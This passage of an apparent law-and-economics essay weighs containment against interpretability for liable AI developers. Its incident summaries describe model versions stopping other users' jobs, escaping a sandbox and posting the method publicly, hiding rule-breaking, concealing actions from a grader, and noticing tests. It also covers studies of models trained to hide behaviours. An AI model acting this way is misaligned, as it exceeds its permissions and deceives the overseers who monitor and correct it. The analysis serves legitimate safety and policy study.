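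Neither tool shows that a pattern causes the behaviour that accompanies it. Researchers test for causes by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it works and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic found that adding patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while adding patterns for negative emotions or careful thinking made them less likely. Strengthening features for rule-breaking sometimes led to the bad action and sometimes made the model more cautious or led it to refuse.

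Given that last result, a developer that suppressed a rule-breaking feature in its phishing agent might make the fraud more common. The developer would need to test how the repair changes the agent's behaviour before relying on it.

### What internal evidence has found and missed

Mythos Preview is a good test of how much internal evidence affects a developer's decisions. Anthropic delayed wide use of the model inside the company for 24 hours while staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

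Over the following weeks, early versions caused a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In another, a tester told it to try to break out of a sandbox. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first let people use them. The problems arose in long sessions on networked computers, which the company's automated tests had trouble imitating.

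Interpretability helped more after the incidents. In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it, and its written reasoning sometimes left its intentions unclear. Its internals showed features for concealment and avoiding suspicion at those moments. In one training episode, researchers found evidence that the model was working out how to hide its actions from the automated grader, which its written reasoning didn't mention.

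Evidence from inside the model also affected how far Anthropic trusted its other tests. Anthropic estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the records from the main set of behavioural tests, and judged this low enough for the results to remain informative. That is still a large share, and if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, those records would be misleading.

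Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitoring had uncovered, and its researchers traced some aggressive behaviour to training data that had rewarded it. They were much less successful at finding general mechanisms behind the changes that training produced. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its results on hacking tests, which require no knowledge of its internals. A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, suggests that incidents can affect risk estimates more than internal studies do. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

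In a controlled experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model being tested.

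The interpretability tools did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. Part of the problem was the investigator, which sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't separate it from noise. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

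The benefit depends partly on whether a model explains its decisions truthfully. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow hidden decision rules and varied whether they explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal methods helped only when they isolated the features that drove the decision. The benefit also varied with the kind of fault in *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models. All three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

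In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately planted the faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours are as helpful with those that arise naturally. The phishing agent's fraud would arise naturally and the agent would conceal it, so a developer would have good reason to look inside the model but no reliable estimate of how likely that is to succeed.

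### Five properties that matter to a liable firm

A liable developer's gain from a precaution depends on how quickly and certainly it reduces harm, how well it covers rare harms, how easily outsiders can verify it, and how useful it is to other firms.

| Property | Containment | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works as soon as engineers switch it on | Existing tools can give results within days; repairs and new methods take longer |
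| Certainty | High for a well-configured sandbox, lower for approvals and filters | Low: a study may find nothing or suggest a repair that fails |
| Rare harms | Can block harm from unforeseen causes, but not through permitted channels | Could reveal a fault before it does harm, if researchers look for the right pattern |
| Outside verification | An inspector can read settings and try forbidden actions | An inspector needs access to the model's internals and the skill to interpret them |
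| Usefulness to others | Software is easy to share, but each firm needs its own settings | Methods are easy to share, but many findings apply to one model |

Containment's advantage in certainty may shrink as models improve. Anthropic reports that outside testers found Mythos Preview could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, but an early version broke out of a different sandbox during the company's own testing. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor, so the developer has to keep paying to maintain it.

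Rare harms are hard to find by watching behaviour. Anthropic's monitors found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. A developer that tested 100,000 sessions of the same kind would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Containment can still help, because a block works whatever the reason for the action. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, and the response to all four is to block the action. The agent may be too eager to finish a task, make an honest mistake, be hijacked by an attacker, or have a goal of its own.

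Interpretability could in principle do better, by revealing the tendency behind a rare act before the act occurs. Anthropic's published work on Mythos Preview doesn't show this. Feature monitoring alerted the researchers to new episodes, but the model was already doing something questionable in them. The monitoring also depended mostly on a list of concepts the researchers had drawn up in advance, so it could miss a harmful tendency that nobody had thought of.

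The difference in outside verification is large, and it matters to courts, insurers and customers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how a removal affects its findings. The access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

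Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose task is to study model internals. In a description Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the work's main objective is to monitor, debug and align training runs, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives a court or a customer less to rely on than an independent verdict would. Even an outsider who confirmed that the research was sound would need to find out whether the developer had acted on it.

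Spending on either containment or interpretability can also benefit other firms. Anthropic has published its sandbox code for anyone to use, and other companies sell sandboxing tools. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists sandboxing suppliers among the companies that sent NIST comments on agent security. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. Those priorities mostly concern what an agent may do and on whose behalf, so the resulting standards are likely to help firms compare containment more than interpretability.

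Interpretability research spreads through shared methods and open models. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models and their investigator so that others could test new tools. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training methods, reported that Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and had tested targeted fixes that kept the wider gains in ability. Any developer can learn from that method, but one model's labelled features are harder to reuse because researchers generally have to train a new autoencoder and label its features for each model.

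### Substitutes or complements

In the formula at the start of this section, containment and understanding are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. The business agent causes $1 of expected harm per run, so a study that led to a repair halving p would save 50 cents. If a sandbox had already cut q by 90%, expected harm would be 10 cents, and the same repair would save 5 cents. A developer with a good sandbox therefore has less reason to study its agent, at least for preventing accidents.

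The formula leaves out the business a developer loses by restricting its agent. If the developer learned that its agent commits fraud only in certain situations, it could block email to strangers in those situations and allow it in the rest. The more business the developer loses to a restriction, the more it gains from learning that it can safely lift the restriction, and in that respect containment and understanding are complements. Understanding also remains valuable for harm that containment can't prevent, such as harm done through email the agent must be allowed to send.

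How much understanding adds depends on the restriction. Claude Code's sandbox blocks a good deal of harm and makes the agent more convenient to use, so understanding the agent better adds little. Keeping Mythos Preview off the general market cost Anthropic a great deal of potential business, so a study that showed how to release the model safely would have been worth far more in that case.

Containment can also make a model safer to study by keeping it away from important systems. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that whoever supervises an agent must be able to observe and understand what it is doing, but adds that misalignment remains difficult to measure. Demand for such understanding can rise after an accident. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports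 that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to explain the security breaches of summer 2026.

A developer can sometimes work out where to place restrictions without interpretability. Anthropic designed its automated check around examples from testing and a log of past incidents, which engineers had gathered by watching what its agents did. There is less evidence on whether studying a model's internals can show where restrictions can be lifted. The closest example is the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, in which interpretability staff took part. It ended with Anthropic opening the model to its own employees, before the company knew how much damage an early version could do.

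## How a strictly liable developer chooses between them

Before releasing an agent, a developer can restrict it, study it, or do both. A study takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if the result might change how the developer releases the agent. An example with invented figures compares what a study is worth to society with what it is worth to a developer that pays for all the harm its agent causes.

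### The choice without a study

Suppose a developer has trained a business agent and is deciding how to run it for the next year. There is a 10% chance that the agent is bad, meaning that training gave it a hidden tendency to commit fraud when fraud would help it reach its goal. Otherwise the agent is good. Good and bad agents behave alike in ordinary tests, so the developer knows the odds but not which kind it has.

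Without restrictions, the agent would earn $100 million over the year. The only harm in the example is a disaster, a fraud large enough to cost its victims $10 billion. A bad agent causes one with probability 6%. A good agent can still make a catastrophic mistake, but the probability is only 0.1%. Expected harm is therefore $600 million from a bad agent and $10 million from a good one. The developer has to average the two, which gives, in millions of dollars,

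0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 10 = 69.

Containment costs $30 million, including engineers' time and the business lost to the agent's restrictions. It removes 90% of the expected harm from either kind of agent. The remaining expected harm is $60 million if the agent is bad and $1 million if it is good, or $6.9 million on average. The developer could also withdraw the agent, which would then earn nothing and cause no harm.

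A strictly liable developer pays for the harm, so it subtracts expected harm from its profit like any other cost. Its expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

- unrestricted: 100 − 69 = 31
- contained: 100 − 30 − 6.9 = 63.1
- withdrawn: 0

The developer therefore contains the agent, spending $30 million to avoid $62.1 million of expected damages.

Comparing averages this way assumes the developer is risk-neutral. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains that a risk-neutral person treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. Many people and some companies would pay more than $10,000 to be rid of that risk.

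### What perfect understanding is worth

Now suppose the developer's researchers could study the agent before release and find out for certain which kind it is. The developer could then choose separately for each kind. The table gives the developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| | Unrestricted | Contained | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad agent | 100 − 600 = −500 | 100 − 30 − 60 = 10 | 0 |
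| Good agent | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 30 − 1 = 69 | 0 |

The developer would contain a bad agent and earn $10 million, or run a good one unrestricted and earn $90 million. Before the study, it doesn't know which result it will get, so its expected profit is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82.

Without the study, it expected $63.1 million. The difference, $18.9 million, is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. This is also the most the developer would pay for the study. The developer gains $8.9 million by commissioning the study if it costs $10 million, but at $25 million the developer does better to contain the agent without finding out which kind it is.

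All of the $18.9 million comes from cases where the study finds that the agent is good. The developer would contain a bad agent with or without the study. If the study finds that the agent is good, the developer can lift the restrictions, which saves $30 million and adds $9 million of expected harm. This net gain of $21 million has a probability of 0.9, so the expected gain is $18.9 million.

As a result, the study makes a disaster more likely. Expected harm rises from $6.9 million when the developer contains every agent to $15 million when it contains only the bad ones. Someone who wanted as few disasters as possible would prefer that the developer ignore the study. The study is still worthwhile when judged by social benefit minus both harm and the cost of precautions, because the extra harm costs less than the lifted restrictions did.

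The general formula for a risk-neutral decision maker appears in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016). Let d be the developer's choice, θ the kind of agent it has, and U(d, θ) its expected profit from that choice with that kind of agent. The value of perfect information is

E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)],

where E is the average over the two kinds and the developer maximises by choosing d. In the first term, the developer learns θ and then makes the best choice, which gives 82. In the second, it has to make one choice for both kinds, which gives 63.1.

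Information that a developer gets for free cannot have negative value, as *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes, because the developer can always ignore it. If the developer has to pay for the study, the net value can be negative.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, stress that information about a risk is valuable only if it arrives before the decisions it could improve. An investigation after a disaster may improve the next release, but it comes too late to protect the people already harmed.

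### Why the study is worth the same to society

Society's gain from the agent is the value of its work minus the cost of containing it and the harm it does. We assume for now that the developer's $100 million of revenue is the full value of the work. Strict liability moves the cost of a disaster from the victims to the developer without changing the total, so every figure in the table is both the developer's expected profit and society's expected gain. The developer's most profitable choices are therefore also the best for society, and a perfect study is worth $18.9 million to both.

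Under strict liability, victims receive full compensation after a disaster, so in money terms they are equally well off whether or not the developer studied its agent. Only the developer gains or loses from the study, so the developer's gain equals society's gain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle use this argument to prove that the private and social values of information are the same under strict liability.

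The result goes back to Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle restate it, strict liability leads risk-neutral injurers to obtain information whenever that is best for society, and then to take the right amount of care. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, similarly conclude that under strict liability, people buy the right amount of legal advice about what they would properly owe if they caused harm.

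In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, the injurer knows how likely an accident is at each level of care but not whether it would do a little damage or a lot. The developer in the example knows how much damage a disaster would do but not how likely its agent is to cause one. This difference doesn't affect the argument for a risk-neutral developer, because its decision depends only on probability multiplied by damage.

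Under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*), so it doesn't have to ask what the developer knew. The same survey adds that injurers still choose optimally when care has several components, even if the court cannot see some of them. Containment and interpretability are two components of a developer's care.

A developer that spends $10 million studying its agent gets no discount on the damages if the agent causes a disaster. But the study informs its decisions before release, which raises its expected profit from $63.1 million to $72 million after the cost of the study. In this baseline, strict liability therefore has no bias towards containment. The claim that it gives developers no reason to understand their agents is based only on what happens in court and omits those earlier decisions.

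### Tools that make mistakes

No current interpretability tool can sort agents perfectly. Suppose a tool catches 80% of bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Suppose also that the developer contains every agent the tool flags and runs the rest unrestricted. This gives four possible outcomes, with profits in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Probability | Profit | Probability × profit |
|---|---|---|---|
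| Bad agent, flagged and contained | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Bad agent, missed and unrestricted | 0.02 | −500 | −10 |
| Good agent, flagged and contained | 0.09 | 69 | 6.21 |
| Good agent, cleared and unrestricted | 0.81 | 90 | 72.9 |

The total is $69.91 million, so the tool is worth about $6.8 million, a little over a third of the value of perfect understanding. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any evidence about the same question (*Value of Information*, 2017).

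Missed agents account for most of the lost value. Each miss turns a contained bad agent, with an expected profit of $10 million, into an unrestricted one with an expected loss of $500 million. A false alarm costs only $21 million, because the developer restricts an agent that it could have run freely. If m is the share of bad agents that the tool misses and f the share of good agents that it wrongly flags, the tool's value in millions of dollars is

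18.9 − 51m − 18.9f,

or zero if that is negative, since the developer can ignore the tool and contain everything.

The developer should therefore set the tool to flag agents readily. If a more sensitive setting caught 90% of bad agents but flagged 20% of good ones, the tool's value would rise to about $10 million. Even at the original setting, a flagged agent is slightly more likely to be good than bad, but the developer is still right to contain it.

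By the same formula, a tool with a 10% rate of false alarms is worth nothing unless it catches at least about two thirds of bad agents, because otherwise an agent that passes is still too dangerous to release without restrictions. In the AuditBench experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified the planted behaviour in 58% of its attempts with the best tool. A tool that caught 58% of bad agents would be worthless in this example even if it never raised a false alarm. The comparison is rough, since the investigator had to name the hidden behaviour, not just detect that there was one. But it suggests that existing tools may not give a developer a good reason to lift a restriction.

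A weak interpretability tool is worth as little to society as it is to the developer. If developers spend little on interpretability because today's tools miss too much, a different liability rule would not make studies that use those tools more informative. Research that improves later tools is different, because other developers may share the benefit.

### Cheap and expensive containment

The value of understanding depends heavily on what containment costs. Containing a good agent removes $9 million of expected harm, so if containment costs less than $9 million, the developer should contain every agent, good or bad. A study could not change that choice, so it is worth nothing to the developer or to society. Claude Code's sandbox may be close to this case for many tasks, because it makes the agent more convenient to use.

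Let c be the cost of containment in millions of dollars. Between 9 and 40, the value of perfect understanding is

0.9 × (c − 9).

If containment costs more than $40 million, containing a bad agent loses money, so a developer that knew its agent was bad would withdraw it. If containment costs more than $62.1 million, a developer without a study would run the agent unrestricted, because containment would cost more than the expected damages it avoided. The value of understanding then stays at $50 million, however much containment costs.

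| Cost of containment ($m) | Best choice without a study | What a study would change | Value of perfect understanding ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Contain | Nothing | 0 |
| 20 | Contain | Lift restrictions if good | 9.9 |
| 30 | Contain | Lift restrictions if good | 18.9 |
| 50 | Contain | Lift restrictions if good, withdraw if bad | 37.9 |
| 70 | Run unrestricted | Withdraw if bad | 50 |

In the last row, the study is valuable because it prevents disasters, since the developer would otherwise have run a bad agent without restrictions. At $30 million, it only let the developer lift restrictions on good agents.

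An imperfect tool is worth using only at a higher containment cost than a perfect one would be. With the tool that catches 80% of bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, about one in 40 of the agents that pass is still bad. Containing an agent that has passed would remove about $21.8 million of expected harm. Unless containment costs more than that, the developer should contain every agent and ignore the tool.

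Understanding is also worth more when containment works badly. Suppose containment still costs $30 million but removes only half of expected harm, perhaps because agents have become better at escaping from sandboxes. Without a study, the developer would still contain its agent but expect to earn only $35.5 million. With perfect understanding, it would withdraw a bad agent, run a good one unrestricted, and expect to earn $81 million. Understanding would therefore be worth $45.5 million, more than twice the $18.9 million it is worth when containment removes 90% of expected harm. Improving containment from 90% to 99% has a much smaller effect, reducing the value of understanding to about $18.1 million.

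The zero in the first row of the table depends on two simplifications. One is that containment is all or nothing. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, the injurer can adjust care by small amounts, and better information always reduces the total cost of care and accidents because it lets the injurer choose a slightly better level of care. A developer that could raise or lower a daily limit on emails would also gain, though perhaps only a little, from knowing more about its agent.

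The other simplification is that the developer learns from the study only which kind of agent it has. Suppose it also learns how to turn a bad agent into a good one for $20 million. With containment at $30 million, the value of understanding would rise from $18.9 million to $24.9 million. With containment at $5 million, it would rise from zero to $3.9 million, because the developer could both repair and contain a bad agent. Cheap containment therefore removes one reason for studying an agent, but others may remain if researchers can turn their findings into working repairs.

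### How sure the developer already is

Understanding is worth most to a developer that is close to undecided about how to release its agent. In the example, with containment back at $30 million and no repairs, the developer is close to undecided when the chance of a bad agent is about 4%, and a perfect study is then worth about $20 million. At 50%, the developer will almost certainly want restrictions, and the same study is worth $10.5 million. At 1%, the developer would run the agent unrestricted, and the study is worth $5.1 million.

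These figures depend on what the developer believes, and it may be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a bad agent at 1% when the true figure is 10%. It will run the agent unrestricted and refuse to pay more than $5.1 million for a study. At the true odds, running the agent unrestricted yields an expected $31 million, and a study would raise that to $82 million. The developer is turning down an expected gain of $51 million, all of which would be its own. Strict liability makes the developer pay for its mistake, but only after a disaster, and disasters may be too rare for it to learn from them in time.

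Developers sometimes misjudge their models, as Anthropic did with early versions of Mythos Preview. But a mistaken belief can push a developer towards either choice. A developer that overestimates the danger may contain a harmless agent, and one that underestimates it may take too few precautions of any kind. Such mistakes are a reason to doubt that developers will respond to liability as well as the example suggests, but they don't make the liability rule itself favour either choice.

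### What heavy spending on containment shows

With the original figures, if a perfect study costs $25 million, the developer will spend $30 million on containment and nothing on interpretability. Society would make the same choice, because the study is worth only $18.9 million. An outsider who saw only the budget might wrongly conclude that strict liability had made the developer indifferent to understanding its agent.

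If the price of the study fell to $10 million under the same liability rule, the developer would buy the study and contain the agent only if it turned out to be bad. Its expected spending on containment would fall from $30 million to $3 million.

Heavy spending on containment is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. To show bias, a critic would need to estimate what the neglected study was worth to society, subtract its cost, and explain why the developer valued it differently. Public budgets don't contain that information, and the developer may have only a rough idea of it.

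### The assumptions behind the result

The developer and society value understanding equally in the example because of five assumptions:

- The developer can pay for a disaster in full.
- The study has no spillovers, so nobody else benefits from what it finds.
- The developer receives the whole benefit of the agent's work and bears the whole cost of restricting or delaying it.
- Courts trace every disaster to the agent that caused it, and charge the developer for no others.
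- The developer is risk-neutral.

A developer with limited assets, or one whose rivals can copy its findings, may value a study at less than society does.

The assumption about benefits and costs is also hard to meet. A developer that delays a release for testing can lose customers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose a perfect study costs $5 million and delays the release long enough for a rival to take $15 million of the developer's profit. The developer would refuse the study, since it would give up $20 million for something worth $18.9 million. If the rival's agent served those customers equally well and safely, the study would cost society only $5 million, for a net gain of $13.9 million.

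Competition may also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which firms pay an AI provider for access to its model and compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This doesn't show that they invest too much for society, because industry profit is not the same as social benefit. But it does mean competition could raise or lower a developer's interest in safety, depending on the market.

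The public can also lose when a developer delays or restricts access. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, examines a developer that gives some users early access while keeping out a potential attacker. In the main case, full liability is best if the early-access period is long enough. But if the delay harms the public too much, a shorter period with only partial liability can be better, so full liability is not always the right benchmark.

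### When victims cannot trace the harm

Attribution matters because an agent can hide what it does, as the phishing agent did. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Incentives to study an agent are less simple.

Suppose victims can trace only half of disasters to the developer, so it expects to pay half as much. Without a study, it would still contain its agent. But it would value perfect understanding at about $23 million, because lifting restrictions on a good agent would add $9 million in harm but only $4.5 million to the developer's expected payments. The study is still worth $18.9 million to society, so this developer slightly overvalues understanding its agent.

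If victims can trace only a quarter of disasters, the result reverses. The developer would run the agent unrestricted unless a study showed that it was bad. Society would gain $51 million from that study, but the developer would pay at most $10.5 million for it. Strict liability is then too weak to make the developer spend enough on either understanding or containment, so it does not favour one over the other.

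Courts could in principle correct this by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) proposes damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If a quarter of disasters lead to payment, damages should be four times the harm. For a $10 billion disaster, that would be $40 billion, which few developers could pay. Shavell also warns against making firms pay for harm they didn't cause. A polluter that had to pay for every cancer in its area, including those with other causes, might have to close a factory that was worth keeping open.

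Untraceable harm can also distort what a developer chooses to study. Kaplow and Shavell find that people buy too much advice about the errors they expect courts to make, even under strict liability. Similarly, a developer might pay to find out which of its agent's actions leave no evidence victims could use. That research would save the developer money by leaving victims to bear their own losses.

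Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that the prospect of liability will discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Liability can't have this effect in the baseline, because nothing the developer learns can increase what it owes for a given disaster, but it can if the research leaves records that help victims prove the agent caused their loss.

Suppose victims can trace a quarter of disasters without such records and all of them with the records. Without a study, the developer runs its agent unrestricted and expects a profit of about $82.8 million. With a perfect, free study, it makes better choices but pays for every disaster, and expects $82 million. It would therefore refuse the study, though the study would be worth $51 million to society. Ramakrishnan's worry can thus be justified even when liability doesn't depend on fault. But the developer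 gains less than $1 million by refusing, and that gain would disappear if courts could trace most disasters without the developer's research.

### Developers that dislike risk

A possible payment of $10 billion would frighten most companies, so assuming risk neutrality is more convenient than realistic. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that part of the result holds without this assumption. When no insurance is available, a risk-averse injurer under strict liability still gains from information, and its gain still equals society's if the injurer's own dislike of risk counts as a social cost. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't lead developers to stay ignorant.

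Risk aversion affects what developers do with what they learn about an agent. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a risk-averse injurer without insurance may take either more or less care than would minimise the total cost of care and accidents. A risk-averse developer might therefore restrict an agent even after a study had found it to be good. Insurance could remove the fear behind that decision, though it can also change how much the developer gains from studying its agent.

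## How the choice changes when courts examine care or knowledge

In the example so far, a perfect study of the business agent is worth $18.9 million both to a strictly liable developer and to society. The two values match because the developer pays for every disaster. Under negligence, the developer pays only when a court finds it careless, so the study's value to the developer depends on what the court considers careful.

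The table shows the example under other rules, with the same 10% chance of a bad agent and the same $30 million containment cost. Profits are expected values in millions of dollars, and the developer always chooses the most profitable option.

| Rule | If the study finds a bad agent | If it finds a good agent | Profit with the study | Profit without it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
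| Strict liability | Contain: 10 | Unrestricted: 90 | 82 | 63.1 | 18.9 |
| Negligence, with containment always required | Contain: 70 | Unrestricted: 90 | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | Contain: 70 | Unrestricted: 100 | 97 | 70 | 27 |
| Strict liability, with triple damages after a study | Withdraw: 0 | Unrestricted: 70 | 63 | 63.1 | −0.1 |

### When courts always require containment

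Suppose courts define reasonable care as containing every business agent, whatever the developer knows about it. A developer that contains its agents then owes nothing, even after a disaster. Without a study, it earns 100 − 30 = 70, and the victims bear the $6.9 million of expected harm that containment does not prevent.

With a study, the developer still contains a bad agent and earns 70. If the agent is good, it can lift the restrictions, accept that a court will find it negligent after any disaster, and pay the $10 million of expected harm. That earns 90, so its expected profit is

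0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88.

The study is therefore worth $18 million to the developer, only $0.9 million less than it is worth to society. Lifting the restrictions on a good agent adds $9 million of harm but raises the developer's expected payments by $10 million, because the developer must now also cover the $1 million that victims bore under the restrictions. So even when a court gives no credit for understanding, the study keeps most of its value to the developer, as long as the developer can skip containment and pay for the harm.

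It may not be able to, because an American jury could decide that the developer deliberately skipped a required precaution and award punitive damages. If total damages came to three times the harm, running a good agent unrestricted would earn 100 − 30 = 70, the same as containing it. The study would then be worth nothing, and the developer would contain every agent without finding out which ones needed it.

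### When courts consider what the developer knew

A court might instead ask what care was reasonable given the developer's knowledge. A developer that knows only the average odds should contain its agent, because $30 million of containment avoids $62.1 million of harm. A developer that has shown its agent to be good need not, since it would be spending $30 million to avoid $9 million of harm. It escapes both the cost of containment and liability, and earns the full 100. Its expected profit with the study is

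0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 100 = 97,

so the study is worth $27 million.

The study is worth $27 million to the developer but $18.9 million to society, and victims bear the difference. Their uncompensated losses rise from $6.9 million when the developer contains every agent to $15 million when it contains only bad ones. If the study cost $25 million, the developer would buy it and gain $2 million, while society as a whole would lose $6.1 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that negligence generally makes information worth more to injurers than to society when informed injurers meet the standard of care and so owe nothing.

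The same rule can also give a developer a reason to avoid learning whether its agent is bad. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of a bad agent at only 1%. Containment is then not worth its cost, so without studying the agent, the developer can release it unrestricted, escape liability and earn $100 million. If the developer does the study, it must contain the agent if it turns out to be bad, which lowers expected profit to $99.7 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $300,000 to avoid the study, even though the study is free and worth $5.1 million to society.

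The effect is larger when containment is expensive. If containment cost $70 million, a developer that had not studied its agent could again release it unrestricted without being negligent. A developer whose study showed the agent was bad would have to withdraw it, so doing a study would lower expected profit from $100 million to $90 million. The developer would therefore refuse a free study worth $50 million to society.

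Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain these reversals by showing that, leaving aside risk aversion, a developer judged by its actual knowledge gains from information only if informed developers spend less on care, on average, than uninformed ones. With the original figures, an informed developer spends an average of $3 million on containment and an uninformed one spends $30 million. When the chance of a bad agent is 1%, the informed developer spends an average of $300,000 and the uninformed one spends nothing.

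### Negligence rules that reward the right amount of study

Negligence need not produce these distortions. Shavell's 1992 article on liability and information compared several versions of the rule, and *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises the results. Under "complete" negligence, a court examines both whether the developer should have done the study and whether it took enough care afterwards. Under "optimal knowledge" negligence, the court examines only care, but expects the care that a developer would have taken after the right amount of study. Both versions lead to the right amounts of study and care.

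The example shows how complete negligence does this. A $10 million study is worth more to society than it costs, so the court requires it. A developer that skips it is liable for all harm and earns $63.1 million, while one that does it earns $97 million − $10 million = $87 million. A $25 million study isn't worth its cost to society, so the court expects containment instead. A developer that bought the study and lifted the restrictions would be liable for the harm, and would have paid $25 million for a study worth $18 million to it.

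Shavell found that negligence fails when courts set the standard by what the injurer actually knew or by what turned out to be true. Complete negligence avoids that failure, but it requires the court to estimate what the study would have cost and how much it would have improved the developer's decisions. For an interpretability study, those estimates would depend on how many bad agents the available tools catch, which researchers don't yet agree on. Under strict liability, the developer makes the estimates instead of the court.

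### Investment in better precautions

Developers can also invest in making precautions cheaper or more effective. *The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) compares how strict liability and negligence affect this investment. Goeschl and Pfrommer describe that paper and a later article by Endres and Tim Friehe as mainly finding that strict liability gives firms the best incentives.

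One reason is that, under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care gains nothing from reducing the harm that remains. Suppose a research project could raise the share of harm that containment prevents from 90% to 99%. If the developer has not studied the agent, that would prevent a further $6.2 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would save that amount in expected damages, but under negligence a developer that already contains its agent owes no damages and would save nothing. That developer would prefer a project that cut the cost of containment by $6 million, even though it does slightly less good.

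Endres and Friehe find this kind of mistake in a model of polluting firms in *Led on the Wrong Track?*. Under strict liability the firms choose the innovations that are best for society, but under negligence they may choose the wrong kind of innovation as well as the wrong amount. Jacob (2015) considers research that affects both the cost of care and the level of risk in *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law*. How well negligence performs depends on how the regulator defines due care, but strict liability still does better.

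Other models qualify that ranking. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2012) studies two competing firms and finds that investment under negligence depends on when the policymaker sets the standard and whether each firm has its own standard. This matters for AI because if courts raise the standard whenever a developer invents a better safeguard, developers have a reason not to invent one. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) finds that negligence can be less sensitive to spillovers than strict liability is, if the standard is close to the right level.

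Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, find less support for strict liability. They use figures from the American car market to model a monopolist that develops self-driving cars and decides how much to invest in safety and when to start selling. A stricter rule that makes the cars safer in the long run reduces safety investment in the short run and slows adoption. Negligence encourages early investment without making later cars less safe. A developer choosing when to release an agent faces a similar decision, so the advantage of strict liability in the simpler models may not hold where timing matters.

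### How findings can hurt the developer

In the models above, information affects liability only through the developer's choices. In a lawsuit, the developer's findings can also be used as evidence against it. A researcher's report warning that the business agent might commit fraud could help victims show that the harm was foreseeable and that the agent caused their losses.

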